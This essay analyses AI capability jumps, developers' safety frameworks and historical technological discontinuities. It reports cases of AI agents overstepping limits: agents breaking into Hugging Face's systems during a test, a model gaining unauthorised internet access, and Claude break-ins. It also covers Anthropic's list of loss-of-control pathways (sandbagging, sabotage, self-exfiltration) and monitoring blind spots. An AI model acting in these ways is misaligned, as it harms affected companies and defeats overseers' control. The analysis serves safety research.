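The useful category is the middle one, between a strange test result and extinction. Public arguments often skip it, and a government that plans only for extinction will be unprepared for a rogue system that shuts down ports for a month.

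Stix and colleagues also point out that a malfunction, as well as misalignment, could cause a loss of control if the system has enough access. They call a society that has given AI systems this much access vulnerable, and recommend giving them only the tools and permissions that a job requires. That advice is useful whether or not capability jumps, because people can restrict a system's access without knowing its hidden capabilities.

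The taxonomy's categories suit sudden events much better than slow ones. The taxonomy leaves out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. It measures severity by economic impact, which would probably miss gradual disempowerment anyway, since the economy might grow quickly while it happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a large group of AI agents a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kumari reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it.

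During a test set by OpenAI, the agents broke into another company's systems, apparently because the access was useful for the task. This is a small-scale example of the behaviour Carlsmith predicts, and it is evidence for his claim about alignment.

The incident is much weaker evidence about permanent loss of power. The agents were apparently concerned with a single test. An agent with such a shallow motive can do a lot of damage, but it has no obvious reason to resist people once the test is over. OpenAI later paused some of its training. The damage was far below Carlsmith's $1 trillion, and the incident probably counts as a deviation in the Apollo taxonomy.

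Gradualists expect small failures to give a warning, and the Hugging Face attack did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits it with prompting Anthropic to go back through its own tests. Claude models have also broken into real systems in four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when in fact it was connected. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic found no evidence that these models coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. These incidents look more like dangerous mistakes than the Hugging Face attack does.

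### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually detailed attempt by a developer to show that its models won't cause a catastrophe of this kind. It covers models up to 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2. The section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" is about a model that uses its access inside an organisation to interfere with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

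Anthropic lists eight ways humans could lose control of AI, excluding honest mistakes by a model. A model could do poor safety research on purpose, either broadly or on selected projects. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

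The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some of it Anthropic already knows about. Some could be unknown but pervasive, meaning that it would appear across many kinds of input. The rest could be unknown and appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

and the total is the sum of the three. Anthropic says that the known misalignment does little catastrophic harm. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, since earlier models with similar training showed none and its tests should have revealed it. It is less confident about misalignment that depends on context, but thinks that the expected harm is low and that people would probably catch the behaviour in time.

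One reason to expect monitoring to catch a model trying to escape human control is that the model would need many attempts to succeed. Suppose monitoring detects one attempt in five. If the model makes 20 attempts and detections are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But if all 20 attempts use the same blind spot, monitoring may catch none of them.

Nearly everything depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. If the models do have these capabilities, clean test results mean little and monitoring fails too. As in the bank example, the failures share a cause. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that it is dangerously misaligned,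 and people fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If it does, the chance of misalignment is 20%, and people fail to prevent 80% of the harm. Averaging each figure across the two cases and multiplying the averages gives about 0.26%. The correct answer is about 0.9%, more than three times as high, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case.

The evidence for the first claim is that models do badly when tested on disguising their actions and on reasoning without writing the steps down. This evidence is relevant, but it will stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gave the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason for thinking that it couldn't undermine its own assessment. Developers are working hard to remove that limitation.

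Anthropic rates the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty, although its separate claims would support "very low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

For present models, thezvi broadly accepts the "low" rating but doubts much of the reasoning. He objects that Anthropic wrote the list of eight pathways and then explained why each is under control, which provides little evidence about dangers that aren't on the list. He also thinks the focus on deliberate harm is a mistake, because much of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. He finds it odd to call harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated", because he sees little reason to expect Anthropic to stop harm from misalignment that is everywhere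 and that it still hasn't found.

His sharpest criticism is about detection. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only when it went back through roughly 141,000 test transcripts after the events at OpenAI. That search missed a fourth, from January, which came to light after Anthropic found more transcripts in August. In its defence, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These were also outside tests, whereas its strongest claims about catching misbehaviour concern internal use. Still, Anthropic relies on noticing misbehaviour, and it took about seven months to notice the January break-in. In its filing with regulators, the company concedes that monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and could miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK.

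METR also reviewed the section. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk is low. That agreement is some evidence of low risk, but the review was not an audit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

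A capability jump would weaken this argument more than it would weaken Carlsmith's. Much of Anthropic's confidence comes from experience with earlier models, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Relying on that experience is fairly safe for Model 2, because Anthropic judged it only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger, and after another step of that size, years of experience with weaker models would be much less informative about the new one.

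## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish rules about what they will do when a model becomes capable enough to make a threat model realistic. These rules define *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's in its Frontier Safety Framework. Some laws now require developers to publish such documents, but the companies still set the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them.

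### From a harmful pathway to a safeguard

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. It calls this a Critical Capability Level and tests how close each model is to it. If a model reaches a lower *alert threshold*, Google investigates and plans a response. If it reaches the level itself, Google has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Before releasing the model, Google also has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

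Analysts reduce the threat model of a small group seeking a biological weapon to one capability, helping people with little training through the technical work. They test for it partly with troubleshooting questions, and if a model does too well, the developer adds classifiers that block dangerous answers. Focusing on this capability leaves out the group's need for materials and secrecy, so a model can cross the threshold while an attack remains very hard. The questions are also a poor measure of the capability, as the contrast between o3's high scores and the results of the laboratory trial suggests.

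### The wording of the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, was the fifth version that year. Version 3.1 of Google's framework dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the company still based its approach on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

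| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a potentially catastrophic weapon. CB-2: a substitute for "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to new weapons of this kind | High: meaningful help for novices in making a known threat. Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new one, or making one without human help | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
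| Cyber attack | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

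Anthropic is the most specific about biology. For its CB-2 threshold, it imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and asks whether a model could replace an expert whose skills only a few hundred people have. The weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so it counts the total effect of many small improvements. For its misuse thresholds, Google also compares a model with having no generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider that a competitor's public model is just as capable and less protected. That brings back the problem with marginal risk, since each company can use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

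Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is odd given how well its models can attack networks. It does have a threshold for misaligned systems with wide access to sensitive assets, the subject of the Risk Report discussed above.

The threat model about coups gets much less attention. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, all developers should show that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to follow this recommendation if other developers don't. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now.

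Anthropic's research threshold includes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as the earlier pace would have brought in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation also has to be plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or compute. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

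The July revision also settled how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools restored it, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue instead of speeding up. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

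### What crossing a threshold changed

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. Anthropic therefore keeps its classifiers, security controls and searches for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

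OpenAI's cyber classification rose faster. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out Critical. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level, about seven months after the first High rating. Because the February rating was only precautionary, the ability itself may have grown over a shorter period.

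In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, even though it was also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI also sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, though it will probably last only months if open-weight models keep following closed ones as closely as they have.

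Capability thresholds only partly explain the year's pauses. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so a threshold played a part. On 20 September, a model in training used a badly configured address system to get limited internet access, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

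A capability threshold would not necessarily have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A model can be more likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions without being more capable. A safety case should cover this behaviour, but a threshold based only on capability will not detect it.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also delayed its next model, moving pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, back by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard.

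Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect in February 2026. It had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

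Anthropic's current policy still includes two promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have good safety measures, it will also delay to match those measures. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, so crossing a biological threshold doesn't trigger either promise. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

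*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, judges it better to admit such constraints than to retain promises that a company won't honour. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The November delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company paused when nothing obliged it to. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and outsiders can't rely on voluntary pauses.

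### How much can change between two tests

A test protects people only until the next one if ability grows little in between. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Over a gap between tests, it grows by a factor of

2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

If a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests six months apart. A model with a one-hour horizon would be followed by one with a horizon of nearly three hours. If progress were ten times faster, the horizon would double every 0.4 months, or 15 times between tests.

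| Gap between tests | Growth at today's pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 32,768 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 181 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |

If the trend held, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 16 years of full-time work between one test and the next. The trend may not hold over such a range, so the figure is only illustrative, but a testing schedule that is comfortable today would be useless at that speed. To limit growth between tests to a factor of 2.8, a developer would have to repeat them about every 18 days.

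The gaps in the table are realistic. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyses a significantly more capable model separately when it releases one, and an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks. Its original policy called for tests every three months, but it changed this to six in 2024 after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

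In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests were not designed to provide the safety margin its policy mentioned. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

A tenfold speed-up probably wouldn't happen all at once, and developers might anticipate it. Google says it may test more often if the rate of progress makes its margin inadequate. This would work if the acceleration built up over several test cycles, but if most of it happened within one cycle, Google would find out too late that it needed to test more often.

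### Buffers and earlier tests

The simplest remedy is a *safety buffer*, which means acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's early policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example would use up that buffer in almost ten months. At twice the pace it would take about five months, and at ten times the pace about one. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing could support a precise one.

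Larger buffers cause more false alarms, so a buffer works well when progress is steady but is impractical against a large jump. Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of one month of work. At today's pace, an alert at about a third of that level covers a six-month gap. At ten times the pace, the alert would have to go off at a horizon of about 18 seconds to cover the same gap. Every useful model would trigger it, and the developer would needlessly block legitimate biologists and security researchers.

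Testing during training shortens the gap between tests. Google checks versions of a model after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access, and IT之家 reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This control depends much less on capabilities improving smoothly than a half-yearly test does, but it works only if somebody notices the problem and the model hasn't found a way around the controls.

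Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI concedes that its requirements slow releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It acknowledges that such safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The documents would therefore be weakest when a model had just become much more capable.

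Tests before internal use matter most for loss of control and for coups, neither of which requires a public release. Google requires safeguards against misuse before external release but not before internal use. For its AI-research thresholds, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, though it may continue developing the model without them. Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. This would delay a company's own research. He called his six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

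InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed changing the measure, with shared capability limits based largely on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers could pass a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They can calculate perplexity throughout training, so they would not have to wait for a finished model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous with little change in its perplexity.

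### Developers as their own judges

Under these frameworks, the company that has spent heavily on a model decides whether that model is too dangerous to sell. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 critique, calls the governance section thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, which leaves little to hold the company to.

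Developers can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026 and announced two weeks later that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. The company said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", which may well be true, since early thresholds were crude and needed fixing. No public evidence shows that Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under the old wording. Requiring an outside body to approve such changes would make their timing much less of a concern.

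The companies' main response is to invite outside assessment. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask the assessors to leave confidential material out of their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers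 a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

Another complaint is that "cannot rule out" is weak evidence, because it describes what testers don't know and can be true of a harmless model. Opus 4, which got stronger safeguards on this basis, was among the models in the laboratory trial that found no large benefit for novices. The phrase was a much better guide in cyber security, where OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating 25 days after using it. Developers are right to act on uncertainty when the possible harm is large and the safeguard is a filter on a few topics. Uncertainty would be a much worse basis for stopping all development, because testers can rule out less as models improve. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that ruling out its AI-research threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments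 that are more subjective than we would like".

Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. A model's results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, for example by letting it try several times or reason in steps. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Google tries to allow for attackers who work harder at elicitation than its own testers do. It has a better check for AI research ability, which is whether its models are speeding up the company's own work.

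Safety assessments become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because AI may also do more of the assessing. Anthropic warns that much of the evidence could then be suspect, since a deceptive model could manipulate it. It recommends very high standards of proof at that point. Those standards would be hardest to meet during rapid progress, when people would have the least time to check the work themselves.

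## What counts as a sharp jump, and why some expect one

Test schedules and safety buffers can fail if AI capabilities jump, but people who warn of a jump mean different things by it. Some mean that a measure of AI will suddenly move far off its earlier trend. Others mean only that progress will be very fast, that a small gain will have huge effects once it crosses a threshold, or that a company may have a system nobody outside knows about. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

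### Four meanings of "jump"

The first atomic bombs are the standard example of a *discontinuity on a measure*. Engineers compare an explosive's power with that of the same weight of TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which nobody could have predicted by extending the earlier trend.

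*High but steady speed* involves no such break. If a quantity doubles every month, it is 4,096 times as large after a year. That would look like a leap to someone who checked it once a year, but someone who checked it monthly could predict the next value quite accurately. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people confuse the two ideas when they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

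Near a *threshold*, a small, smooth change in one quantity can completely change the outcome. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the multiplication factor is the average number that go on to split another atom. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.999, essentially none are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses these numbers to argue that AI that improves itself could behave in the same way.

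The last meaning is a *surprise to outsiders*. Suppose a developer's internal model gains two points a month on some index, and the developer releases a new version once a year. The staff see steady progress, while everyone else sees a 24-point gain in a day. Regular reports on internal models would remove this kind of jump, but they would not smooth out a real discontinuity.

The atomic bomb was several of these at once, since it relied on a chain reaction and was built by a secret project. However, in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, attributes the size of the leap mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. It also finds no clear leap in cost. An early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 with development costs included,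 against roughly $10,400 for a ton of TNT. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

This is a useful warning against relying on one measure, but not a very reassuring one. People in a city that a single aircraft could now destroy had little reason to care about the cost per ton. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's related point that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Defenders benefit from a smooth curve only if they were watching it beforehand and knew what it meant for them.

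### Measuring a leap in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. For a trend that rises by a fixed amount each year,

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose the best result five years ago was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

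For an exponential trend, the same method involves counting doublings. On Grace's rounded figures, explosives doubled in power about every 500 years before 1945. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts used more detailed data and got about 7,000 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the new value lies well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and deciding whether it does takes judgement.

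These cut-offs are much too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. METR's time horizon doubles about every four months, so a ten-year discontinuity on that measure would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. An overnight eightfold increase would be a one-year discontinuity, too small to count even as moderate, yet it would take away a year that defenders had expected to use to prepare. The historical rarity of large discontinuities therefore doesn't rule out harmful jumps in AI.

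### Ten large leaps in history

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Of these, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Many of these discontinuities came from sparse or noisy records, and only ten events produced one that was both large and robust. The table combines AI Impacts' estimates with Grace's descriptions.

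| Event | Measure | Change | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | From over a week to hours | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Much faster than the first cable | 1,335 |
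| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | About 1 mile to 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | About 2 to 4,500 times TNT | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from 14 hours | About 500 |
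| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | About 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero | 140 |

Several of these events happened when steady progress in one respect finally allowed progress in another to count. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner six years later, but it couldn't cross an ocean. By the time aircraft had the range to do so, in 1919, they were far faster than ships, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day to reflect years of gradual improvement. Similarly, a missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at thousands of knots, so the first intercontinental missile to make it was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

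Other leaps happened because hardly anyone had been trying to improve the thing being measured. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than its owners could profitably fill, and the Paris Gun gave up accuracy and destructive power for range. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities on average, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. This fits the idea that progress is smoother on things people care about because they work hard at them.

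The most worrying pattern for AI is that sharp changes in the rate of progress tended to coincide with discontinuities. This happened at least once in 14 of the 15 trends that had such changes. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year around the time of the 1987 discovery. Grace considers this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and defenders should not treat it as a one-off.

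AI Impacts was looking for examples of discontinuities, so it chose trends that it thought likely to contain them. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, robust discontinuity, and that share is better read as an upper limit for similar technologies than as an estimate. Four of the ten events also came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. However, AI Impacts may have missed some discontinuities, because it followed some trends only for short periods.

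The count also depends on which curve one extends. If ship sizes had been growing at an increasing rate, as the naval data suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. Similarly, an AI result that looks like a jump to someone who expects a constant rate of progress could be on trend for someone who expects progress to accelerate.

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 2% chance of one over 20 years. These discontinuities accounted for about 14% of the progress on average, so planners who ignore them because they are rare could miss a good deal. The two AI trends in the study had no discontinuity of ten years or more. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend. The best chess program of 2008 was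 about four years ahead, which would be extraordinary in a field with today's doubling times.

### A missing insight

People who expect a sharp jump usually accept that such jumps are rare but argue that AGI will be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* collects their arguments. One is that general intelligence may depend on a fairly simple idea that nobody has found yet. A simple idea can be found in one step, and if it is also very valuable, that step brings a great deal of progress. Paul Christiano, in his debate with Yudkowsky, calls such an idea "secret sauce".

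AI Impacts replies that people have already discovered many simple things, yet large discontinuities are still rare. To expect one in AI, we would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the issue with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks an intelligent system is a large collection of tools and knowledge, so most innovations improve only a small part of it. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* makes a similar argument by imagining an economy with 100 equally important parts. If one part grows tenfold, the whole economy grows by only 9%.

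Christiano adds an economic reason to doubt sharp jumps. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that making something valuable generally takes many ideas. Many people look for improvements in a valuable field, so they are unlikely to leave a large and easy one for a single team to find. The Wright brothers could know things others didn't because few people were looking and the first aircraft was worth little.

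Yudkowsky replies with counterexamples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, used mostly familiar AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, shocked biologists with how well it predicted the shapes of proteins. And a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth of its transactions. He argues that having most of the ingredients doesn't give you most of the result. In a later conversation, "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", Christiano says Yudkowsky is overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo was.

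Yudkowsky is right that we learn little from counting ingredients, since the system may not work until the last one is added. But computer Go was a small field with little money in it, so a well-funded newcomer could plausibly do much better than everyone else. General-purpose AI now attracts huge investment and many of the best researchers, which makes an overlooked improvement less likely. One is still possible, especially if most companies are refining the same method and the missing idea is part of a different one.

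### Humans and other apes

Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a few changes to an ape's brain could make such a difference, a few changes to an AI system might do the same.

Christiano thinks the comparison misleads because evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science or build machines. An ability can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. If general reasoning is very useful, they will build weak versions of it as early as they can, even if that is slower or more expensive, and improve them gradually. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets people build on what others have learned. A lone human without that knowledge would also struggle to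 build a reactor.

Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to design power stations. Since this took relatively few genetic changes, he argues, some change to a mind must open up many new abilities at once. He accuses Christiano of explaining away this example and then going back to assuming that progress is smooth, without giving evidence for it.

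I̶n̶ this exchange, Yudkowsky has shown that an abrupt gain is possible, but not that AI will take that route.

He concedes that today's training methods may be different, because they learn many shallow patterns from huge amounts of data. That difference seems to have mattered so far. Language models became useful for programming and research while they were still much worse than people at other work, which is closer to what Christiano expected. But a gradual start doesn't guarantee that later steps will be gradual.

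### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of resources that current methods can't use well but that a new method could exploit immediately. The resources might be computing hardware or knowledge, such as scientific papers whose findings nobody has connected.

The hardware version relies on training an AI system taking far more computing power than running it. Suppose a developer trains a system on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each finished copy needs ten chips. When training ends, the same chips can run 1,000 copies. If the system can do a skilled researcher's job, the developer immediately gains the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. Yudkowsky goes further and imagines a developer finding a working design, then building a version 100 times larger just by adding hardware.

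AI Impacts thinks the argument about copies is confused. All software is easy to copy, but a new audio player doesn't transform the world, because it replaces millions of copies of a slightly worse one. In the example, the chips would already have been running 1,000 copies of the previous system. If that system was nearly as good, little changes. Copying therefore can't create a leap, though it can make an existing one much more consequential. AI Impacts similarly argues that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as much as they could get.

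That second reply is stronger now than when AI companies were small, because the leading developers already spend enormous sums on hardware. But those purchases also increase the compute available to a better method. A company that found a way to train equally good systems with a tenth of the compute could use its existing data centres without waiting for new ones. A long halt to training could also create an overhang if chip factories kept working. If the available compute tripled each year, the first training run after a two-year halt could use nine times as much as the last one before it.

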